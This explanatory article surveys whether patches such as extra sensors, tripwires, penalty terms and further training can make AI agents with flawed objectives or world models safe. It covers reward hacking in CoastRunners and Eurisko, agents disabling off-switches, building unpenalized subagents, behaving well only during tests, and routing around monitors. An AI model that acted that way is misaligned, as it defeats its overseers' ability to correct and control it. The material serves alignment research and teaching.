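# Adding safeguards to AI agents whose basic design is flawed

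## What a flawed design is and what can be added to it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Some alignment proposals start with a design that its designers know is flawed. For example, the agent may be scored on the wrong thing, or its model of the world may leave out something true. The designers keep the design because nobody knows a better one or because a better one costs too much. To contain the behaviour that the flaw causes, they add safeguards such as another sensor, a test that shuts the system down, a penalty in the score, or further training. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether such additions can make a flawed agent safe, and especially about whether they keep working as the agent becomes more capable.

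### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The simplest agents apply fixed rules to what they currently perceive. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) contrasts these with three other standard types: agents that keep an internal model of their surroundings, agents that plan towards a goal, and agents that use a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) to pick the outcome with the highest number.

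A planning agent with a utility function has three parts: an objective that scores outcomes, a world model that predicts which outcomes would follow from an action, and a search through the available actions or plans for one with a high predicted score. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a simulator, which predicts how the world would change under an action, from a planner, which compares the resulting futures.

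One formula puts the parts together. Write $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability that the world model gives to outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $U(o)$ for the score of that outcome. The agent takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

which is the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. The designers' intentions enter this formula only through $U$ and $P$. If they wrote down the wrong $U$, a better search gets them more of the wrong thing.

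In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number the agent receives as it acts. Reward is immediate, so the agent also needs an estimate of value, the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards. In an example from lecture slides by Rose-Hulman (2020), a US engineering college, every step gives a reward of −0.04 and the large rewards of +1 or −1 come only at the end, so a state with a small negative reward can still be well worth reaching. The agent's policy is its rule for turning situations into actions. Training searches over policies by adjusting the policy towards higher total reward, and the finished policy may do no explicit planning.

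Language models trained this way usually have no component identifiable as the world model either, but the three-part description still roughly fits. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable goal-directed agent determines, within a bounded error, a model of how its environment responds to actions.

### Conceptual defects and implementation bugs

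*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while a team was fine-tuning a language model on human ratings. This alone would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term, and the two reversals together preserved the pressure towards natural-sounding text. The model therefore learned to write fluently whatever the raters liked least. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. This was an implementation bug because the code departed from the design, and correcting the sign removes the fault.

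Three years earlier, the AI company OpenAI described a different kind of case in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats round a course but earn points by hitting targets along the route. The company trained the agent on the points, assuming they would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. A line-by-line check of the game and the learning algorithm would have found nothing to correct. The mistake was choosing the points as the proxy objective, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want.

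A flawed design has a conceptual defect, which is an error in what designers have built an agent to want, or in what they have made it able to believe, that would remain even if they implemented the design perfectly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an imagined agent that exploits a buffer overflow (a memory error) in its reward code, and a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Careful engineering and formal verification might fix the overflow but would not fix the robot's behavior. Both cases are usually called reward hacking, and a search for high scores makes no distinction between them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem in today's large models is mostly of the robot's kind, a systematic result of optimizing capable systems against imperfect evaluators.

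*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of flawed proxy objective. Some include the right considerations but weight them wrongly. Others measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average travel time. A third kind measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways and pushes traffic into side streets.

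An agent's world model is defective if it cannot represent something true. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI, which is not itself computable, is therefore a different kind of thing from every environment it can consider, and that it treats the world as separate from itself, connected only by a fixed channel for actions and observations. This makes it a Cartesian agent, one whose world model places its own reasoning outside the physical world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and events in that world can change it. Giving AIXI a better objective would not give it the belief that it is part of the world.

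More accurate information does not fix a bad objective either. When Pan and colleagues increased random testing in a simulated epidemic to give a policymaking agent more accurate information, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true score fell slightly.

### Patches and repairs

A repair removes the defect by changing the objective or the world model, while a patch blocks or discourages the bad behaviour without removing the defect. For the boat, scoring the agent on finishing the race would be a repair, and deducting points for hitting the same target twice would be a patch.

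*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that maximizes how often its programmers press a button, which they do whenever they like its behavior. The agent can get more presses by seizing the button than by pleasing the programmers. They could seal the button in a box, or have the box punish attempts to tamper with it, but an agent that understood the arrangement would still gain by taking control of the box. Daniel Dewey's proposed repair is for the agent to evaluate the predicted outcome of every plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite the function is then scored by the existing version, which assigns the rewrite no value. This removes the incentive to seize the button, but it does not settle what the utility function should contain, so a repaired design can still have a different defect.

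One kind of patch is an extra sensor, because several measurements together are harder to fool than one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests scoring an agent with several proxies for its intended goal and taking, for instance, their average or minimum, but notes that some bad behaviours may fool all of them at once.

A tripwire stops the system when it detects a specified sign of danger. A simple one, from *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), switches the agent off if its score is much higher than expected, on the assumption that it is tampering with its reward. (The boat might not have triggered this rule, since a very good racer could plausibly beat the average human by 20% without cheating.) *Superintelligence 13* (2014) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version, which tests the system without its knowledge and may include "honey pots", temptations that only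 a badly motivated system would take. An agent capable enough to recognize the trap can avoid it and misbehave elsewhere.

With a penalty term, the agent maximizes $U - \lambda D$, where $U$ is the original score, $D$ measures the unwanted behaviour and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that behaviour counts. Whether this works depends on how well $D$ measures the behaviour. To keep an agent from disrupting its surroundings, a designer could penalize "empowerment", roughly how much control the agent's available actions give it over what happens next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives two examples of how this penalty can fail. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it offers a single yes-or-no choice. An agent could also lower its penalty by destroying a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

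Auxiliary training is extra training, added to the main training to correct or contain a behaviour. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a default step in building language models, but it is not always enough. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models learned to rewrite their own reward functions on rare occasions. Neither retraining them not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

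Developers can combine these forms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) accepts that a perfect training objective is extremely hard to design and intervenes in the finished model instead. The method subtracts the model's average internal activations when it is not reward hacking from those when it is, which gives a direction. While the model runs, a probe measures how far its activations lie along that direction, and the system pushes them back only if they pass a threshold. The method reduced reward hacking, and directions found in coding tasks also worked on ordinary language tasks. The experiments did not include models trained to evade the probe.

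### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard training or planning pushes towards high scores on the agent's objective. Pan and colleagues varied something close to it, chiefly by changing the size of the neural network. In one simulation the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that no car on the highway had to brake. Average speed rose, but the car on the ramp stayed where it was and average travel time got much worse. Across nine flawed rewards, the true score fell in five cases. In four of those the drop was sudden, and the behaviour of smaller networks gave little sign of it.

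A patch tested only on the smaller networks would not have been tested on stopped cars. *Context disaster*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, makes the general point. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies a weak agent can find and $\Pi_2$ the larger set open to a stronger one. Tests showing that the highest-scoring policy in $\Pi_1$ is acceptable don't guarantee that the highest-scoring policy in $\Pi_2$ is, even though the objective is the same. A stronger agent may also understand that its developers are testing it, and behave well until the tests end. Arbital's *Patch resistance* concludes that whatever developers patched until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

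*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true score. It proves that, over the set of all policies, every proxy is hackable apart from trivial exceptions. Subtracting a penalty from a proxy produces another proxy, so the result also covers patched objectives. The theorem shows only that such a change of policy exists, and a particular search may never find it. Safety therefore has to come from restricting the policies or the search, or from not optimizing a reward at all.

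More capability does not always lead to more hacking. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no damage at any size tested. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, finds that stronger models show a smaller gap between their results on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same specification, because they are better at building what the specification requires. Even the strongest models kept some gap. Capability evidently improves both the intended work and the search for loopholes, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the task.

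### The toaster comparison

The best-known objection to patching comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible if it accepts or assists correction and shutdown by its operators. *Corrigibility* argues against trying to give an agent with an imperfect objective this property by adding penalties for actions such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. If the agent's objective differs from the one its programmers intended, it still gains by making them believe that the two are the same. A penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the written definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a cooling element that someone adds to a toaster to counteract the heating coil, after finding that the design burns bread.

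There are two claims here, and they need different support. One is a prediction that a smarter-than-human agent might get round limits that looked solid to the people who built them. The other is a rule of design. It is a mistake to run a search that would harm its makers if it succeeded, even when they are confident that it will fail. No record of successful patches could refute this rule. The rule is easier to follow when the flawed design can be repaired, but the same paper's proposals for removing the bad incentives, in the small case of a shutdown button, did not meet all of the paper's requirements.

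Engineers routinely make safe systems out of parts they do not fully trust. A fuse does not improve bad wiring, but it is still worth installing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this approach, known as defence in depth, to AI. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than with the single safeguard. Even if they usually fail independently, a 1% chance of some circumstance that defeats all ten brings the total risk back to about 1%. Failures may also be becoming less independent where AI systems check one another, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models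 improve.

*Superintelligence 13* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who is less worried. He sees this as an engineering problem and expects people to change the algorithms of any AI whose decisions they regret. This assumes that people will still be able to make such changes, which Soares and colleagues doubt. They grant that it is easy to make a simple agent stop at the press of a button, but the difficulty starts with agents that can consider disabling the button.

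The two camps are closer than the toaster suggests. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* repeats the comparison and then recommends safeguards anyway, as fallbacks. A nuclear power station has a containment shell, but nobody plans for the core to melt down on Tuesday. What remains in dispute is whether a plan may rely on the shell, running an agent with a known defect because a patch stands in the way. Where nobody has a repair, refusing to rely on patches means not running the agent, and its developers may be unwilling to accept that. Whether they should depends a good deal on the particular defect and the particular patch:

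- What is the defect, and would it survive a perfect implementation?
- Does the addition remove the agent's incentive to behave badly, or only obstruct some ways of acting on it?
- With the addition in place, what is the highest-scoring plan, and is it harmless?
- Can the agent's actions disable or mislead the safeguard, or can further training teach it to get round it?
- Do the safeguard and the agent fail in the same circumstances?
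- How much optimization pressure did the tests apply, compared with what the agent will apply in use?
- Is there a repair, and what would it cost?

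## Why blocking one bad plan often produces a similar one

If designers forbid the plan that a score-maximizing agent would choose, the agent switches to the highest-scoring plan that remains. Plans with similar scores often achieve them in similar ways, so the replacement tends to resemble the forbidden plan and do similar harm. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names the problem after this replacement, which is the permitted plan most similar to the forbidden one.

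### The arithmetic of a penalty

Suppose that plan A scores 100 on the proxy objective and is harmful. Plan A′ scores 99 and is equally harmful, and plan B scores 60 and is good. The designers anticipate A and subtract a penalty from its score. Any penalty above 1 point makes the agent choose A′, and raising it further changes nothing because the agent has already dropped A. To get B, the designers must take more than 40 points off A and more than 39 off A′, so they have to know that A′ exists.

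Real problems contain many more plans. Let $m$ be the number of harmful plans that outscore B, and suppose the penalty misses each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. The agent chooses B only if the penalty covers all $m$ of them, which has probability

$$(1-q)^m.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the penalty holds about 90% of the time when there are 10 such plans, 37% of the time when there are 100, and almost never when there are 1,000. To keep that rate at 90% with 100 plans, the designers would have to cut $q$ to about 0.1%. A more capable agent can find more plans, so $m$ grows with capability even if the penalty stays the same.

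The independence assumption makes this too pessimistic in one way. Plans come in families, and a penalty on giving people heroin covers heroin in the morning and heroin in the afternoon together. If the penalty always covered or missed all 100 plans at once, it would hold 99% of the time. (With layers of safeguards, shared failures raise the risk. Here they lower it, because a single gap is enough to cause the harm.)

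The formula is too optimistic in another way. Designers write a penalty with certain plans in mind, usually ones they have already seen, so it is most likely to miss plans they have not thought of. A stronger search finds more of those plans, so $q$ probably rises with $m$. A weak agent, however, may never find the one plan that the penalty misses, and a patch can last a long time for that reason alone.

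### Where the similar plans come from

According to Arbital, blocking one bad plan is likely to produce a similar one when a search selects plans by their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the relevant plans, and the objective does not fully capture what the designers value. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it does not meet the third condition. A chess program can tell exactly which final positions are wins, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play. Companies facing a new regulation often meet all three conditions. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, they tend to adopt a close variant that barely complies.

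Some problems are "patch-resistant", meaning that after a simple fix, the same difficulty is likely to reappear somewhere else. Arbital traces most alleged cases to two sources. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. For example, an agent can do more towards almost any goal if it stays switched on. If it is penalised for deleting its shutdown code, it still has a reason to find another way to keep working, such as building a second system to carry on after the shutdown. Changing the goal does not help much, because most other goals give the agent the same reason.

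The other source is the complexity of human values. People care about many things that do not reduce to one another, and the outcome that best fits a short description of what they want will usually be one they would hate. Arbital illustrates this with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a kind of brain state. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers how to invent a new one. They then penalize forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans a separate machine to do so. When they penalize machines, it plans to pay people. Once they block that too, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

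The programmers penalize the campaign too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. It looks safe until it becomes capable enough to prevent further edits and finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. Each penalty worked on the plans it described, but the AI's harmless behavior after the last one was no evidence that the programmers had ruled out every bad plan.

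This thought experiment favors the programmers by assuming that they catch each plan before the AI carries it out. It also assumes, less favorably, that the AI learns nothing from a long series of corrections except which acts are now penalized. A person would have understood the objection by the second drug. Arbital's answer is that people find such instructions simple because they already have the concepts. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very irregular boundary, which a written penalty has to specify without relying on the word.

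A problem that seems to need endless patches may still have a fix. Early AI researchers who worked in formal logic wrote increasingly elaborate rules to handle exceptions, such as that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Causal models later supplied the concept they had lacked and produced the right inferences without a list of exceptions, as Arbital recounts. Nobody has yet found a comparably compact concept for human values, and if values really are complex, there may not be one.

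The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus improvised penalties looked doomed for many reasons, so he expected sensible developers to be working on something else. The reply was that any advanced agent will probably take the maximum of something over a rich set of options, whatever its stated design. They did not settle the question. Researchers kept studying maximizers with penalties, though mostly with general penalties rather than lists of forbidden acts.

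### Eurisko and the naval game

The best-known real case, from the early 1980s, involves Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. *EURISKO* (1983), by the program's creator, Douglas Lenat, describes using it to enter a US tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so nobody could check every design. The game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants in 1981 brought something similar.

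Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and sank only 5, but the enemy would still run out of ships first. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for normal weapons to hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

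Another tactic exploited the rule that every fleet must keep some of its tonnage in the rear as fuel tenders, or supply ships. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to see what happens when two separate parts of a design coincide. Lenat recounts in a companion paper how this heuristic led Eurisko to use warships as tenders. When a front-line ship suffered moderate damage, it changed places with an undamaged warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this exchange, but other players had used it only when they had little left besides tenders.

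The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They prohibited repairs, slowed the exchange of places and banned another of the program's designs, a fighter that could fly to the battle without a carrier. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. The new rules made many of the 1981 designs illegal or useless, but they did not weaken the search that had produced those designs. Most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still worked, including one that recommended nearly extreme designs. The new fleet consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again.

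According to a wiki article on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the organizers told Lenat after the second win that they would cancel the tournament if he entered again, and he agreed to stay away.

The rules were a flawed objective for the organizers, who wanted something more like a plausible battle, but not for Lenat, who was trying to win the tournament. He also guided the search. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every 12 hours of it he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. Lenat claimed 60% of the credit for himself and gave the program 40%, though he credited it with all the innovative designs. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suspects that even 40% is too much. The division of credit matters for the history of machine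 learning, but less here, since a person and a program together found ways round the new rules within a year. The statement that loopholes increased is harder to assess, because it is Lenat's own judgement and he gives no count.

Eurisko also had a loophole. The program gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000, depending on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics it invented, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it. After careful monitoring, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

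He found this type of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including whatever safeguard he wrote against them. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. This was still a patch, since a heuristic would still have gained from false credit, but it was better than the tournament's rule changes because it blocked a whole method of cheating rather than one use of it. The code was also easier to protect from Eurisko than it would be from a more general agent. Eurisko's heuristics could act on it only by editing it, whereas a more general agent might persuade a programmer to edit it.

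### Penalties for side effects

Designers could avoid listing forbidden acts by penalizing any large disturbance to the world. Such a penalty might cover harmful plans that nobody has thought of. At each step the agent would receive

$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for its task, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $d$ measures how far the current state $s$ is from some baseline state $s'$. An agent asked to make an omelette could still break eggs, because the reward would outweigh the penalty, but it would walk round a vase. The hard part was choosing the baseline and the measure. Between 2018 and 2020 researchers revised both several times, and most revisions led to a new failure.

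Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, began with the measure. A simple one asks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act then brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their replacement, relative reachability, is an average over all possible states of how much harder each one has become to reach:

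$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\bigl(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, and $R(s; x)$ is higher the more easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Both measures were tested in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal. With the simple measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could recover it, as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

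The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works if nothing else in the world changes. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent using this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would have moved the world irreversibly away from its starting state. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while an agent penalised using relative reachability and this baseline scored 0.

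Researchers therefore tried an inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer had a reason to interfere. But this baseline failed in a different gridworld, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counted as a disturbance. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The agent without a penalty scored 0.98 here. In both cases, the penalty caused a harm that the agent mostly avoided without it.

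Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared each action with doing nothing at that one step. This stepwise inaction baseline charges the agent once for rescuing the vase, at the moment it earns the reward, and gives it no reason to undo the rescue. They also changed the measure, in a method they called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

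$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong goal and want to correct it later, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Nobody has to know what the right goal is, because an act that makes many random goals harder to achieve, such as breaking expensive equipment, probably makes the right one harder to achieve too. In the test with a crate, five random goals were enough to prevent the agent from pushing it into a corner.

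The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that is about to lose power and disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The formula also needed another correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase breaks only several steps later, by which time the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The planning agents therefore predicted what would happen over the following steps if they took the action and then stopped, and compared this with what would happen if they did nothing from the start.

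Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. A good agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
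| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, no planning with a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the full version passed every test, and it had a perfect model of a very small world. The penalty's designers had also chosen tests for failures they already knew about, so the results provide little evidence about failures they had not thought of. Krakovna and colleagues, who adopted a stepwise baseline when they revised their own paper, pointed out one such failure. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the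 car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious objection in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* and set it out again in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). Attainable utility preservation measures what one agent could achieve. That agent could build a subagent that isn't subject to the penalty. The subagent would pursue the original reward as hard as it could, while keeping the first agent's abilities where they would have been if the first agent had done nothing. It could hinder the first agent when those abilities were about to grow, or help it when they were about to shrink. The penalty would stay close to zero however much the world changed. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the penalty discourages the agent from becoming powerful, so the agent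 makes something else powerful instead.

The inaction baseline does not rule this out, though the trick may be easier or harder to arrange in a world that keeps changing. It is also unclear how much the balancing would restrict the subagent. The gridworlds provide no evidence on this, because they contained nothing an agent could use to build another agent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same general form of penalty to language-model agents, with a more modest aim. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models, and penalizes an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during use, raising it after a violation and lowering it after safe actions, to keep violations close to a rate chosen by the user. On a modified set of software-engineering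 tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent near the target rate. This is useful, but the guarantee applies only to the average rate of detected violations. It does not cover harm that nobody recognizes, and it is not enough for kinds of harm where even one violation is unacceptable.

### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Armstrong has also suggested that patches might work better if the agent treated them as examples of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so they add a rule about blue vases, and later another about red ones. The robot could work out what these rules have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Armstrong hopes that, with enough varied patches, an agent might infer restrictions nobody had written down, even one against imprisoning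 small children.

In the earlier calculation, this would make the gaps in the penalty coincide. A robot with the concept of a vase applies the same rule to vases of every colour, so a hundred colours are hardly more dangerous than one. This works if the rule the designers have in mind is also the simplest rule that fits their examples, as "don't break vases" is. But sometimes the wrong rule is simpler. If people deliver an agent's reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is much simpler than any description of what those people value.

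A harder problem is that designers write patches only for the harms they notice. Their patches about vases fit "don't break vases when the designers will find out" as well as they fit "don't break vases". Broken vases that nobody discovered would distinguish the two rules, but there are no patches for those. Armstrong has a similar worry, that the agent will learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. Designers could supply some of the missing cases by labelling imagined plans, including plans in which nobody finds out. This would probably help, though they would again have to think of the plans themselves.

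If the rule that the agent has learned becomes one more penalty in the score it maximizes, its search will favour plans that the rule penalizes too little. Learned detectors of cheating have the same problem.

Vases are an easy case because one ordinary word covers all of them. In the happiness story, every early patch concerns drugs, and "don't drug people" fits them all but does not cover altering brains to produce their own opiates. To rule that out, the agent would have to infer why people object to the drugs, and a few patches contain very little information about that. An agent that already knew a lot about human values could fill in the rest. Language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, so Armstrong's suggestion is more plausible for them than for an agent that starts with only the patches, though they would still have to act on what they know.

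Developers could test for this by giving an agent only the early patches in a series and checking whether it already avoids the plans that the later ones forbid. Eurisko would probably have failed this test. Someone who knew why the organizers had banned repairs and slowed the exchange of places might have guessed that they would not welcome a ship that sinks itself, but Eurisko had no concept of a realistic battle. Lenat thought this lack of common sense helped it win.

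## AIXI: damage sensors, punishment and schooling

AIXI's best-known defect is that its world model cannot include the machine that does AIXI's reasoning. Its defenders have suggested extra sensors, punishments and training to make it behave as if the model included that machine. Nobody can build AIXI, so the debate about these patches has relied on thought experiments and a few theorems.

### How AIXI chooses an action

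At each step, AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. At the start it knows nothing about the environment except that some computable process produces the percepts, so it considers every such process, or program, at once.

Each program $\nu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. One extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. As percepts arrive, AIXI multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to them. Its prediction for the next percept is the weighted average of what all the programs predict:

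$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a), \qquad w_\nu(h) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} 2^{-K(\nu')}\,\nu'(h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and percepts so far, and $\nu(h)$ is the probability that program $\nu$ gave to the percepts in it. AIXI then considers every percept that might follow each available action, the best action after each of those percepts, and so on to the end of its planning horizon. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

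*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because it could learn any learnable task. A rough approximation has learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI itself cannot run on any computer. Hutter described it as computable in the limit, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can do even this for AIXI, although one can for a version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it would still need far too much computation to be practical.

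### Why an anvil looks harmless

The programs AIXI considers can describe the robot body that carries out its actions and the computer inside that body. None of them can fully describe AIXI itself, because AIXI is not computable. Similarly, no program that AIXItl considers can fully describe AIXItl, because AIXItl is larger than any of them.

The formula also treats each action as an input that every program receives from outside. AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing the best action at every future step, using its complete record. It therefore cannot consider that its choosing is a process inside the computer, which a blow could distort or stop, and this makes it a Cartesian agent.

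The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the consequence the anvil problem. Suppose AIXI is free to design its own experiments and considers dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it. A person in its place would expect to die, but AIXI predicts what it would observe next and how much reward it would receive. If the predicted result looks interesting enough, it drops the anvil.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) examines the obvious patches through a dialogue between a speaker who presents Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's views and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the blow. Bensinger answers that this depends on AIXI's past. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or, if grit had sometimes covered its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the lens was gone.

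### A sensor for its own memory

Xia first proposes giving AIXI more data. A scanner could read the states of the computer's transistors and add them to AIXI's observations. From these readings and its cameras, AIXI could work out in detail how its hardware is built and how the hardware's states correlate with its behaviour.

Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but it would predict the state of its memory cells the same way it predicts the weather. It would still plan as if its next choice will draw on its full record, whatever happens to the cells that hold the record. The scanner gives AIXI better evidence for choosing among its programs, but none of them represents the hypothesis that damage to those cells could change its later choices.

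### Punishment and schooling

Xia next proposes correcting AIXI's behaviour instead of its beliefs. A human supervisor would lower the reward a little as AIXI lifted the anvil, and raise it as AIXI moved away from the rim of a volcano. Engineers would also school AIXI by tampering with its hardware in ways that were just barely safe. They might hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. After enough such lessons, AIXI would have a good model of its own hardware, and the engineers could set it loose.

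Some dangers give no warning. An AIXI looking for a cure for cancer can simply keep away from cliffs, but one that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement destroys it. Lessons about memory tampering have a further problem, because an agent with a damaged memory may forget them. Xia suggests punishing AIXI as it gets close to such tampering, and points out that AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, so after experience with eight deadly things it ought to recognize a ninth.

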